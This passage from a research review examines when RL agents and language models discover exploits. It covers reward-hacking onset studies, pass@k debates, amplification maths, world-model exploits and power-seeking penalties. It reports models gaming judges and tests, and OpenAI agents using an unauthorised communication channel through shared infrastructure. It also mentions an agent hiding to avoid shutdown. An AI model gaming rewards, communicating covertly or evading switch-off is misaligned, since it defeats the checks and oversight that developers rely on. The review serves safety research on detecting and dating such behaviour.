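The bonus was the same size throughout, but the latest onset came seven times as late as the earliest. Onset generally came later for features with low odds ratios. Wang and colleagues suggest that ordinary training reinforces a feature that often accompanies good answers, and may work against one that accompanies bad answers. With only six cases, the pattern could have another cause, such as how rare each feature was at the start. Each case is also a single run, and the repeated runs in *SimHack* show how much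 onset can vary by chance.

The ranges give some idea of how abrupt each change was. Self-praise on the medical questions appeared late and suddenly, after about 460 steps of training, with all 12 dates within six steps of each other. Format took hold much more gradually, with dates spread over 142 steps. The model was also less reliable at producing the format when explicitly asked, getting it right in 66 per cent of attempts, compared with at least 95 per cent for the other features.

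Two of the eight combinations, blessings in the instruction tasks and format in the medical ones, never led to hacking. Wang and colleagues think these features were rare there and might have needed many more steps to produce it. Prime Intellect likewise says that rare hacks "aren't impossible, just slow". EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that Qwen models learned to hack very slowly on about 750 coding problems unless asked to look for hacks. But in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found "only minor differences" in hacking when they doubled training on easy coding tasks from 400 to 800 steps.

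### Loopholes that researchers knew about

In all the language-model experiments, the researchers planted the loopholes or knew about them beforehand, so they could count the right behaviour and date it well. But their results provide little evidence about options that nobody foresaw. *SimHack*'s detector would label a program correct if it fooled the real tests in a new way. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may find patterns outside the study's 14 families. Exposure cannot predict when an exploit missing from the researchers' list will appear, because they would not know what to measure before training. Even a known hack can be hard to measure when it is very rare. EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* points out that many different texts can amount to the same hack.

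Pan and colleagues did come across an exploit they had not planned. They rewarded Riverraid agents for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Some agents found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of a level while the simulation kept running, so they survived without flying. The researchers mention the bug only briefly and do not say at which training step agents began using it.

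Researchers can date some surprises without knowing in advance what to look for. If they have a measure of success that is more reliable than the reward and is not used in training, they can record when rewarded answers start to fail it and work out the cause afterwards. Wang and colleagues also tested an AI agent that searched training logs for changes in the answers without being told which feature earned the bonus. It detected hacking in all six runs and dated the onset to within 20 steps on average, while simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six. Comparing early and late behaviour in this way could also help date surprises like box surfing, which a separate measure of success would miss because a seeker that surfs to the hiders really does find them.

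## Language models: new options or old ones made common

The hide-and-seek agents started from random networks, whereas a language model starts reinforcement learning after training on a vast amount of text, including code, manuals and discussions of how programs fail. This training gives it general information about how files, tests and networks work, but not about what a particular environment permits. In most of the *SimHack* runs, for example, the model could write a test function from the start, but the prompt did not indicate that this would help it pass. A model can therefore be familiar with a kind of option without representing it as available in a particular environment.

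This general knowledge lets language models carry out complicated exploits. An agent that typed random characters would practically never produce a working test function, whereas a language model can write one in a single attempt. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists rewriting tests and exploiting logs and software interfaces among the ways such agents cheat, all of which use ordinary programming skills.

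Some researchers think reinforcement learning only makes common what the base model (the model before this training) already did occasionally. Others think it can produce behaviour that was out of the base model's reach. If the first group is right, developers could in principle find every exploit before training by drawing enough answers from the base model and checking them. Otherwise, some exploits would not appear in any sample developers could practically draw and check.

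Most of the evidence concerns correct solutions to maths and programming problems. It is also relevant to exploits, because the learning algorithm receives only the reward and so reinforces a rare exploit in the same way as a rare correct solution.

### One attempt or 256

Both sides use a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

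pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem in 1 per cent of attempts has a pass@1 of 1 per cent and a pass@256 of 92 per cent.

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 20 per cent of attempts and another in 2 per cent, and training changes these rates to 90 per cent and zero. Averaged over the two problems, pass@1 rises from 11 to 45 per cent, while pass@256 falls from almost 100 to 50 per cent.

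*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in maths, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more problems than its trained counterpart when each had 128 attempts. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 declined.

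Yue and colleagues checked whether a base model given many attempts was just guessing the right number. They read the reasoning behind its correct answers to the hardest problems in a set of school maths questions, and found at least one sound argument for 24 of the 25 problems they examined. Guessing is much less likely to work in programming, where an answer must pass a whole set of tests.

The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, which suggests that training had not introduced a new way of reasoning. But this check used only 16 answers from each model to each of two problems, too few to rule out rare new solutions elsewhere.

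Distillation, which trains a model on worked solutions from a stronger one, did raise performance at every k. Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning stays within the limits of the base model, but they leave open whether much more training would change that.

### Problems the base model never solved

The best-known reply is ProRL, a 2025 study of prolonged reinforcement learning by Liu and colleagues. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the prolonged training extended what a model could solve on tasks where the base model did poorly, namely puzzles with shapes made of letters. Sun and colleagues object that such evidence often comes from large, mixed collections of training problems, which makes it hard to tell how the model acquired the new ability.

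Their own experiment used a single kind of problem. They adapted a puzzle game about sorting robots into a new programming language, so that no model could have seen solutions written in it. A model with 4 billion parameters had a pass@128 of zero on these problems. Ordinary training, which rewarded only programs that passed every test, did not improve the model, because GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every attempt fails.

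Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for the share of tests that a program passed. This reward levelled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test. They used this stage as a warm-up, then switched back to the all-or-nothing reward. The success rate stayed below 1 per cent for about 450 steps, then rose sharply to nearly 100 per cent.

This is a measured case of a late and sudden gain, but the model may have learned a lot during the flat stretch. Each step included 768 attempts, so a success rate of 0.1 per cent would have produced about 350 correct programs over the 450 steps. The rate could have grown a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 1 per cent, without visibly lifting the curve. Plotting the success rate on a logarithmic scale would help to distinguish steady growth from a jump.

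The result shows that reinforcement learning can sometimes teach a model to solve problems it had failed 128 times in a row. But this required partial credit, which the researchers designed for a solution they wanted. Nobody designs partial credit for an unforeseen exploit, although an environment may accidentally reward some of the steps toward it.

Intermediate rewards matter so much because training changes the model between attempts. An option that requires five actions in a row, each with a 1% chance of being tried, comes up about once in ten billion tries. If each action earned some reward and became routine before the next was needed, the agent would need only about 100 tries to find each one, or about 500 in all, plus the practice needed to reinforce them.

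David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, similarly describes self-play as millions of "micro discoveries" stacked on top of each other. In an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues, he recalls that AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, rediscovered the standard corner sequences of human players during 40 days of training, then dropped some of them in favour of its own. No practical number of samples from the untrained network would have shown that those later sequences were strong play.

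A teacher can also provide the missing steps. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared reinforcement learning with and without a little teaching, using five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Without teaching, pass@256 changed by an average of −0.5 percentage points, in line with Yue's results. With teaching, the researchers gave the model worked solutions to 20 problems before each of three rounds of reinforcement learning. The model had needed more than 32 attempts to solve ten of these problems and had not solved the other ten in 256 attempts. Pass@256 rose to 9.8 points above the base model's. A small amount of teaching can thus help a model solve many more problems, but because the help came from outside, this is weak evidence that reward alone would have found the same solutions.

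Including easier problems in training can help a model learn harder ones. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, trained models to multiply numbers of different lengths. When the lengths increased in small steps, the models progressed steadily from shorter numbers to longer ones. When the gaps were large, the models made no progress on the longer numbers for long periods, then either improved abruptly or remained stuck. An ability can therefore appear gradually or suddenly depending on which other tasks the model is practising.

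### What a series of failures rules out

A model with a pass@128 of zero may still have some chance of success. By the calculation used for the 20 hockey runs, 128 failures in a row are reasonable evidence only against success rates above about 2.3 per cent, so an option that works in one attempt out of 50 could still go unseen.

Testing many similar problems gives a tighter limit on the success rate. Sun and colleagues had 100 test problems, so 128 failures on each would make 12,800 failures in total. If the problems were equally hard, this would be good evidence that the success rate was below about 1 in 4,300. But a training run of 500 steps at their settings makes 384,000 attempts. If the success rate were 1 in 100,000, there would be an 88 per cent chance that all 12,800 test attempts failed, yet the training run would contain about four successes even if the model never improved.

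The way researchers draw answers also affects which options they see. When Yue and colleagues tested models, they used a common setting that excludes the least likely words at each point, which together make up the last 5 per cent of probability. An option that depends on one of those words can never appear, however large k is. In their own training runs, they set randomness higher than in these tests, so a model could try things in training that the tests would rarely or never show.

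A success is more informative than a failure because it proves that the option had some probability. But without sampling cut-offs, a language model gives every possible text a probability above zero. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomically large number of attempts, even random words would eventually include a correct solution. The claim that "the base model could already do it" is therefore uninformative unless it includes a number of attempts. Training can easily amplify an option that appears once in 100 attempts, but one that appears once in 10³⁰ is practically absent. If training makes such an option common, calling that amplification explains very little.

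### How many successes it takes

In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) avoided the sampling problem by calculating the probability of a rare action directly from the network. They trained small language models from scratch on 9 million text games, so they also controlled how often the models had encountered the action before reinforcement learning.

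In one game, the agent has to open a chest with a key. The key normally works 80 per cent of the time, but in 5 per cent of cases the lock has changed and only another tool, such as a hammer, will open it. After two failures with the key, the chance that the lock has changed is 57 per cent, so the agent should switch to the hammer. The researchers varied how often players made this switch in the initial training data.

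Nine out of ten runs with small groups of attempts learned to make the switch reliably when it appeared in one in 23 such decisions, but none of 90 runs did when it appeared in one in 232 or less often. Training even cut the base model's small probability of making the switch by between a quarter and a half, because the key still earned most of the rewards. But when the researchers trained for four or eight times as long at the one-in-232 level, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch. The failures in shorter training are therefore weaker evidence than they seem for the view that reinforcement learning only amplifies what is already common.

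They could predict these results by counting groups. GRPO can learn the switch only from a group in which at least one attempt makes it and wins. If q is the chance that a single attempt does so, the chance for a group of N attempts is

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

which is simply pass@N for the switch. Adding up this chance over all the groups in a run gives the expected number of successful groups. With 10 expected, about one run in ten learned the switch. With 35 it was half of the runs, and with 80 it was nine in ten. Changes to the learning rate, algorithm and model size altered the number needed in some cases, but the count of groups always predicted success better than a count of attempts or problems.

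The total number of attempts was a poor predictor of whether a run learned the switch. With 102,400 attempts, nine out of ten runs learned it when the attempts came in groups of 4 or 16, but one in ten did when they came in groups of 256. The groups of 256 covered only 400 problems, of which about 20 would have had a changed lock, so a run could learn the switch from at most about 20 groups.

Splitting the training into separate runs also reduced the chance of learning. A single long run succeeded in nine cases out of ten. When the researchers divided the same amount of training into eight fresh starts, at least one of the eight succeeded in only three cases out of ten. Each restart discarded the previous run's small gains. A developer who looks for exploits with many short runs may therefore miss one that a single long run would find.

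Of 210 runs, 53 learned to switch tools on all nine kinds of obstacle, 138 on none, and only 19 on some but not all. In one run, the agent never tried the alternative tool on one kind of obstacle during training, yet the probability that it would do so rose by 93 percentage points. It had learned a general habit of trying the other tool after repeated failure, and this habit carried over to the obstacle on which it had never switched.

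In this way, an agent can come to represent a familiar kind of option in a particular case without ever having tried it there. Training records therefore can't always show that an exploit is unlikely. Even if no agent has ever used it in a given environment, rewards for similar behaviour elsewhere may already have made it likely.

The models in this experiment had at most 85 million parameters, and the figure of 35 groups applies only to this game and training method. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues looked at a model with 7 billion parameters, but it could not yet play whole games reliably enough for them to repeat the test. Like the exposure formula of Lyu and colleagues, their count works only if a researcher knows which action to measure.

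### What companies report

OpenAI disclosed in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 2026) that its agents had found an unintended way to communicate through shared infrastructure.

OpenAI believes that this behaviour began as a generalisation from other training, in which agents were supposed to work together. If so, the agents had already learned this kind of option and carried it over to a setting where the designers had not allowed it. The tool-switching experiment makes that explanation plausible, but OpenAI presents no comparison with a model that had no training in teamwork.

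OpenAI's statement does include some evidence on timing, which is rare for an incident outside a planned experiment. A graph shows the rate of unauthorised communication rising over one training run. OpenAI made the graph by searching the records afterwards with an automated monitor that it had improved using what it knew about the incident. The graph is therefore better evidence about this behaviour than about others that the monitor was not built to recognise.

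The company selected that run because it contributed to the model mainly responsible for the incident. The statement doesn't give the number of runs in which agents had a similar opportunity and found nothing, so outsiders cannot tell whether agents find such a channel in half of all runs or one in 50.

OpenAI reported that its agents were working on 898 cybersecurity tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of those that agents discussed with each other. That fits the experiments in which models turned to hacking when honest attempts earned little reward. But agents may also have spent longer on the hardest tasks, which would have given them more time to find the channel and more to discuss.

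Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. They received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI's timeline dates the first message to 12 May, during training, so the independent analysis focuses on what agents did with the channel rather than how they first came to use it. Forlini also notes that OpenAI's report omits the prompt given to the agents. Without it, readers cannot judge how far the instructions encouraged the agents to look for unusual routes.

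Most reports provide even less. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that existing incident reporting relies largely on public data, which leaves out sensitive material such as an agent's reasoning.

Companies also decide which incidents become public. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* says OpenAI did not disclose another case, involving a German wiki, because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared". Fortune (2026) reports that the company argued the industry has no standard for such disclosures. But researchers need to know about similar cases to estimate how often agents find the same kind of option. METR's database, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, relies mostly on public reports, and METR warns that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch.

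## Theory: how an option comes within reach

The two possible explanations for late box surfing apply to any option that becomes common only late in training. In slow search, the agent takes a long time to succeed even once. In slow amplification, it succeeds early, but training takes a long time to make the option common. Two derivations show how long each can take.

### The wait for a first success

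Suppose an option takes m correct steps in a row, and the agent takes each with probability p. If the steps are independent and each episode offers one chance, the agent completes the option with probability pᵐ. The first success then takes, on average,

1/pᵐ episodes

With p = 0.1 and m = 6, that is a million episodes. Now suppose the agent learns, for some other reason, to take three of the six steps nine times out of ten. The average wait falls to

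1/(0.9³ × 0.1³) ≈ 1,400 episodes

Training on one thing can therefore bring another within reach, even if the agent has never done it.

The wait also varies widely by chance. If the average is a million episodes and the chance of success in each episode stays constant, about one run in 20 succeeds within 51,000 episodes and one in 20 needs more than three million. Real steps are seldom independent, so the formula is more useful for seeing how steeply the wait grows with m than for forecasting a particular run.

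In practice, the first success may never come. Ecoffet and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to put an object on a particular shelf, rewarding it only when the object was there. PPO ran for a billion frames without receiving any reward.

### The climb from rare to common

Amplification is easiest to analyse with one situation and two actions, the agent's usual action and the option. The policy has a single adjustable number θ, called a logit, and chooses the option with probability

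π = 1/(1 + e^(−θ))

Let Δ be the extra reward that the option earns, on average, compared with the usual action. Exact gradient ascent is an idealised form of training without sampling noise. At each update, it changes θ in proportion to how much a small increase in θ would raise the expected reward. If t counts updates and η is the learning rate, then

dθ/dt = ηΔπ(1 − π)

A small change in θ changes π by π(1 − π) times as much, so

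dπ/dt = ηΔπ²(1 − π)²

While the option is rare, its probability π grows at a rate roughly proportional to π². One factor of π arises because the agent seldom takes the option and so seldom learns from it. The other arises because a given change in the logit changes a small probability less than a moderate one.

The number of updates between two probabilities is the difference in F(π) divided by ηΔ, where

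F(π) = 1/(1 − π) − 1/π + 2 ln(π/(1 − π))

For an option that starts at π = 0.001, with ηΔ = 0.1, this gives:

| Rise in the option's probability | Updates |
|---|---|
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 5,000 |
| 0.2% to 1% | 4,000 |
| 1% to 10% | 950 |
| 10% to 90% | 270 |

The option's probability stays below 10 per cent for about 10,000 updates, and then the option becomes dominant within another 270. The learning rule is the same throughout, but on an ordinary graph the behaviour would seem to appear suddenly. When the starting probability π is small, the wait is roughly 1/(ηΔπ) updates, so an option that began ten times as rare would need about 100,000 updates to reach 10 per cent and would still take 270 more to become dominant.

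Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, derived the same kind of growth for a policy with two situations and two actions. They traced one of the factors of π to the fact that the agent generates its own training data. In supervised learning, a teacher supplies the right action every time, and that factor disappears:

dπ/dt = ηπ(1 − π)²

With η = 0.1, the option's probability now rises from 0.1 to 10 per cent in about 50 updates instead of 10,000. This may partly explain why a few worked solutions helped so much in Cai and colleagues' experiments.

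In this model, amplification takes far longer than search. If each update uses 256 attempts, an option with a probability of 0.001 first turns up after about four updates, so almost all of the 10,000-update delay is amplification. An option that starts at one in a billion would need about four million updates to turn up once and ten billion to become common. If such an option becomes common in a run of ordinary length, something must have raised its probability or its payoff during training, or a few successes must have had a far larger effect than they do in this model.

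### When training makes a good option rarer

With only two actions, exact training always makes the better one more likely. With three or more, a better option can lose ground. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, start from the general rule for a policy with one logit per action. Leaving out the learning rate, the logit of action a changes at the rate

dθ(a)/dt = π(a) × (reward of a − average reward)

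The part in brackets is the action's advantage. For example, a policy might choose three actions 1, 5 and 94 per cent of the time, and the actions might earn 1, 0.9 and 0.1 respectively. The average reward is then 0.149. The best action has the largest advantage, but the policy chooses the second-best action five times as often, so that action's logit grows more than four times as fast.

The second-best action comes to dominate the policy, and the best action then has a low probability and an advantage of at most 0.1. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) reports that training from this start takes more than 7,000 iterations to move away from the second-best action. With the 1 and 5 per cent swapped, the policy is close to optimal after 100 iterations.

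The best action can even become less likely for part of training. When the best, second-best and worst actions have probabilities of 2, 70 and 28 per cent, the second-best action's logit grows 24 times as fast as the best action's, and the best action's probability falls. A researcher who measured only this period might conclude that training was eliminating the best action.

Part of this delay comes from the learning rule. Mei and Osband give more weight to actions that are both better than average and surprising, and less to rare actions that do badly. Their method escapes much faster from the same starting point, but it gets stuck in a case they construct where different situations share parameters.

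Options that take several steps add another difficulty. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) analyses a task with a long chain of situations. In many of them, the logit of the best action falls until the policy has improved enough elsewhere in the chain, because that action is worth taking only if the agent also acts well at those other points.

Sharing one network between situations can also delay learning an option. In the example from Schaul and colleagues, the two situations share a parameter, so learning the right action in one makes the wrong action more likely in the other. When the agent starts out performing poorly in both, it has a more than 50% chance of beginning in a region where performance in one improves at the other's expense. In a version with eight situations, training passed through several plateaus, each exponentially longer than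 the one before.

### How the formulas compare with measured onsets

Under the amplification formula, the wait for a rare option is inversely proportional to its starting rate times its payoff, so plotting the wait against that product on logarithmic scales should give a slope of −1. In a fairly direct check of this, Lyu and colleagues measured a slope of −1.03 across the 12 first onsets in their experiments with AI judges.

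The formula also implies that rewards should arrive faster as the option spreads. During a rise from 4 to 9 per cent, which is roughly what counted as an onset for most of the exploited patterns, the average rate would be about 1.5 times the starting rate. Lyu and colleagues observed 1.2 to 2.6 times the starting rate.

Their results also support using advantage instead of raw reward. They ran 12 pairs of experiments that differed only in whether the maths problems were hard or easy. In seven pairs, the model exploited the judge only on the hard problems, and the reverse never happened. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of answers to hard problems and nearly two thirds of answers to easy ones, so the reward for an accepted exploit exceeded the average reward by much more on the hard problems. The hard and easy problems also came from different sources, which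 could explain some of the difference.

One failed prediction also supports this. After the researchers blocked the leading exploit in one run, they expected another pattern to replace it because the model produced that pattern often enough. The judge accepted the pattern 30 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for the model's answers in general. The pattern had almost no advantage, and its use stayed flat.

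Some comparisons in *SimHack* showed that onset does not always follow starting rate. The general rule suggests that this is because an exploit's advantage changes with the model's average reward. Suppose an exploit earns 0.6 on average. When the model's average reward is 0.2, the exploit has an advantage of 0.4 and grows. If the model learns to solve more problems honestly and its average reaches 0.7, the advantage is −0.1 and the exploit declines. It can recover if harder problems bring the average back down. A starting rate therefore predicts onset well only while the advantage stays roughly constant.

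The effect of bonus size is harder to reconcile with the simple formula, in which tripling Δ makes every part of the climb three times as fast. Wang and colleagues tried bonuses of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0 for using a particular format. With each bonus, the share of answers in that format took about 140 steps to rise from 20 to 30 per cent.

They conclude that the climb was limited by how hard the format was for the model to produce, not by the reward. The formula cannot represent this difficulty because it treats choosing an option and performing it as the same thing. GRPO's scoring may also have contributed, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group. A larger bonus raises that standard deviation, so the division cancels part of the increase. Repeating the runs without the division would show how much each explanation matters.

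### What brings an option closer

Competition changes both an option's reward and the odds of finding it. In hide-and-seek, learning to climb ramps made some steps of box surfing more likely for the seekers, and once the hiders locked the ramps, surfing became worth learning. The same event can therefore look like slow search or slow amplification, depending on which change one considers.

Starting episodes partway through an option reduces m. If the six-step option begins after its third step, the average wait falls from a million episodes to 1,000. Go-Explore can restart after each step, so at best it would need about 60 tries in all. In practice it has to divide its effort among many saved situations, most of which lead to nothing useful.

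The saving is still large. On the robot-arm task where PPO earned nothing, Go-Explore found ways to put the object on all four shelves, including two behind latched doors. Ecoffet and colleagues also tested an agent that used the same description of the task and earned a bonus for reaching rarely visited situations. It found no reward, even with 50 times as many frames.

Better perception can turn a harmful action into a useful one. Suppose that ten doors look identical to an agent, and pulling the lever gives a reward of 1 at one door and −0.2 at each of the other nine. The average reward is −0.08, so training makes the agent pull levers less often at every door. If the agent can tell the doors apart, training can reinforce pulling the lever only at the door where the reward is 1.

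A better description of situations can also improve the search. Go-Explore averaged over 1.7 million points in Montezuma's Revenge when it organised its archive by selected features, but 43,791 when it used shrunken screen images. In another game, Pitfall, replacing screen images with room numbers and coordinates raised the average from 6,954 to 102,571. But people had to select these features, as they did in the curiosity experiments with boxes.

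Ruling out actions also speeds up search. Khetarpal and colleagues define affordances relative to an intended result. They trained a classifier to predict from experience which actions achieve that result in each situation. The agent can then plan with those actions alone and needs to model only their effects. If six steps each have ten possible actions and such a classifier leaves three at each step, including the right one, random search takes 3⁶ = 729 tries on average instead of a million.

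But if the classifier rules out one necessary step, p is zero for that step and the agent never completes the option. In that work, the researchers specified the intended results, so the classifier may rule out an action whose use nobody intended. Pruning therefore makes expected options easier to find but can make unexpected ones impossible to find, unless the agent sometimes tries actions the classifier has ruled out.

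### Options that exist only in a world model

A learned world model can contain options that the real environment lacks. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained an agent to dodge fireballs in a scenario from the video game Doom. They first recorded 10,000 games of random play. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and a second learned to predict the next set of numbers and whether the player would die.

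They then used an evolutionary algorithm to train a small controller entirely inside this learned simulator, and scored it by survival time. In early experiments, the controller learned to move in a way that stopped the simulated monsters from firing, or made fireballs vanish as they formed. The real game has no such option. The controller could also read the simulator's internal memory, which may have made the trick easier to find. Since the algorithm was evolutionary, the case shows a weakness of learning inside a model that isn't limited to reinforcement learning.

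Ha and Schmidhuber could adjust how random the simulator's predictions were. They trained controllers at five settings and then tested them in the real game, where a run lasts at most 2,100 steps:

| Randomness setting | Survival in the simulator | Survival in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

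At the lowest randomness setting, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the player did, so learning to dodge brought the controller no benefit. In the real game, it did slightly worse than random actions, which survived for 210 steps, but this does not mean it had found a clever exploit. More randomness made the simulator harder to exploit, but too much made it too difficult to learn in.

### Options that a world model leaves out

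When a world model omits a real option, as in the maze with the unnoticed shortcut, planning inside the model cannot reveal the mistake. Adding randomness to the predictions helps only if the model already gives the true outcome some probability.

Ha and Schmidhuber point out that random play was enough for their simple tasks, but that in a harder environment an agent can reach some parts of the world only after it has learned how to get there. They propose a repeating cycle in which the agent acts in the real environment, the model learns from the new data, and the agent trains in the improved model. They also suggest rewarding the agent for going where the model predicts badly. This encourages the agent to experiment in the real environment, but a confident but wrong prediction produces no error until the agent tests it.

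Sometimes the option is missing even from the list of actions the agent considers. *MDPs with Unawareness* (2010) gives the example of a new video-game player who thinks only of the arrow keys and doesn't realise that eye movement is also an action. Its model adds an "explore" action, which may reveal actions the agent did not know about. The model does not specify how exploring works, so it can describe the consequences of a discovery but not how the discovery happens.

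*Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (2019) instead uses an expert's advice to reveal the missing factors. This works in problems with about a million situations, compared with about 1,000 in an earlier robot-motion study that relied on the explore action. But an expert can reveal only what the expert knows, so the agent still has to depend on its own experiments to find an option that the designers themselves did not foresee.

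In *Reverse Bayesianism* (2013), the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for how beliefs should change after such a discovery. Ordinary Bayesian updating eliminates possibilities as evidence arrives, whereas a discovery adds possibilities that had no probability before. Their rule keeps the ratios between the old probabilities unchanged. For example, an agent might think that a pushed box will stay put with probability 0.75 and tip over with probability 0.25. If it then realises that the box could slide, and gives this a probability of 0.2, the old probabilities shrink to 0.6 and 0.2. Staying put is still three times as likely as tipping.

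The rule fixes only the ratio between the probabilities of the old possibilities, so it would permit a probability of 0.02 or 0.9 for sliding. It also doesn't predict when a discovery will occur. Seeing a box slide is also evidence about friction, which could reasonably change the odds of tipping, so the rule applies best when an agent becomes aware of a possibility without learning anything else. A neural network need not follow the rule, since an update that makes one action more likely can change the relative odds of all the others.

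### Telling a first success from slow growth

Researchers can separate search from amplification by recording both when the agent first completes the option and when the option becomes common. In the earlier example with 256 attempts per update, the first success comes at about update 4, and the option reaches half of all attempts at about update 10,100. If search had caused the delay, the first success would come shortly before the option became common. For an unforeseen option, researchers can look through saved attempts afterwards, as OpenAI did with its agents' messages.

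Researchers can also check the shape of the growth. While an option is rare, the amplification formula makes 1/π fall by about ηΔ at every update. In the example, 1/π starts at 1,000, passes 500 after about 5,000 updates and approaches zero at about 10,000. A straight line on a graph of 1/π against the number of updates would be evidence of this kind of growth and would give some warning of when the option will take over. At a probability of 0.001, however, researchers would need about 100,000 attempts from a saved copy of the policy to estimate it to within about 10 per cent.

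EleutherAI tested a less compute-intensive way to estimate how often a language model produces rare exploits. They gave the model the opening words of reasoning that led toward an exploit, let it continue, and corrected for how unlikely it was to produce that opening on its own. At early checkpoints, the estimates were between 100 and 100,000 times too low.

The method did not capture how most early exploits arose. At one early checkpoint, 62.5 per cent of the exploits came from reasoning with no words such as "cheat" or "bypass", compared with 16.7 per cent at a later one. The model seems to have produced exploits by accident before it produced them deliberately. The trend in the estimates still predicted which exploits would become common, but the test mostly compared a model trained on exploits with models that were not. The training was also supervised, so the results may not apply to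 reinforcement learning.

Researchers could get stronger evidence by saving the policy halfway through a plateau and training 20 copies of it with different random seeds. If the delay comes from search with constant odds, the copies should take as long on average to reach onset as a new agent would, and their times should vary widely. If it comes from amplification, they should all reach onset after about half the original wait, with little variation. Shorter waits that still vary widely would suggest that other learning had improved the odds of a first success.

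A second set of copies could also receive a few recorded successes, say ten. In the amplification example, the agent succeeds about 12,000 times before the option reaches 10 per cent, so ten more successes would make almost no difference. If ten are enough to start the rise, the agent mainly lacked a first success.

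## What an agent's own estimate of its power misses before the discovery

Before an agent first completes an option, its own estimates may give the option no value. This is a problem for safety proposals that subtract a power penalty from the agent's reward. The penalty grows when an action changes how much the agent can achieve. Designers can rarely measure that ability directly, so they usually compute the penalty from the agent's own world model or value estimates. A penalty computed this way doesn't account for options missing from that model or those estimates.

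### Two measures of ability

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, proposed a measure of how much control an agent has over what it perceives. They drew on Gibson's idea that animals perceive places in terms of what they can do there. Suppose an agent carries out a sequence of actions A and then reads its sensors, which show S. Its empowerment is

max I(A; S)

where I, the mutual information, is the number of bits that the reading reveals on average about which sequence the agent chose. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its sequences.

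In a world without randomness, an agent's empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes it can reach and tell apart (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013). On an open grid, for example, an agent that can stay put or step in four directions has 3,125 possible sequences of five actions. But it can end up on only 61 squares, so its empowerment is log₂ 61, or about 5.9 bits.

Control that an agent can never perceive does not count toward its empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a neurosurgeon who notices that you can make a particular neuron fire, although you never perceive the result. A seeker that rode a box would perceive that it had moved, so box surfing counts even if the seeker has never tried it. But an agent that calculates its own empowerment can use only its world model, so Salge and colleagues call the result an "approximation of its own empowerment".

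Some estimates leave out unused options by design. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) averages an agent's influence over the situations it meets under its current policy. This is a reasonable way to measure what an agent does, but a route it never takes adds nothing to the estimate.

In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues considered penalising empowerment, because an agent with more control tends to cause larger side effects. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, object that empowerment depends too much on how designers encode the actions. They propose a different measure, the attainable-utility penalty:

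penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here s is the current situation, a is the action that the agent is considering, and ∅ means doing nothing for one step. The designers choose a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random and need not resemble the real task. Qᵢ(s, a) is the discounted reward that the agent could collect for goal i if it took action a and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The vertical bars turn every difference into a positive number, and Σᵢ adds them up over all the goals. The agent then trains on

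R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

where R is the ordinary reward, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the scale is usually the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅).

Turner and colleagues designed the penalty to prevent side effects, but it also covers gains in ability because it takes the absolute value of each change. For example, it penalizes an agent that hides to avoid being switched off, because the agent keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar penalty that counts only losses, so it would not penalize a seeker for gaining access to a fort. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) later presented the attainable-utility penalty as part of a wider effort to stop agents from seeking power.

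### A seeker beside a locked ramp

The numbers in this example are invented. A seeker stands beside a locked ramp, with a loose box nearby, and has never surfed on a box. According to its model, it can reach four cells of the arena in the time it has, but by surfing it could reach 16. Its empowerment is therefore 4 bits (log₂ 16), while its own estimate is 2 bits (log₂ 4).

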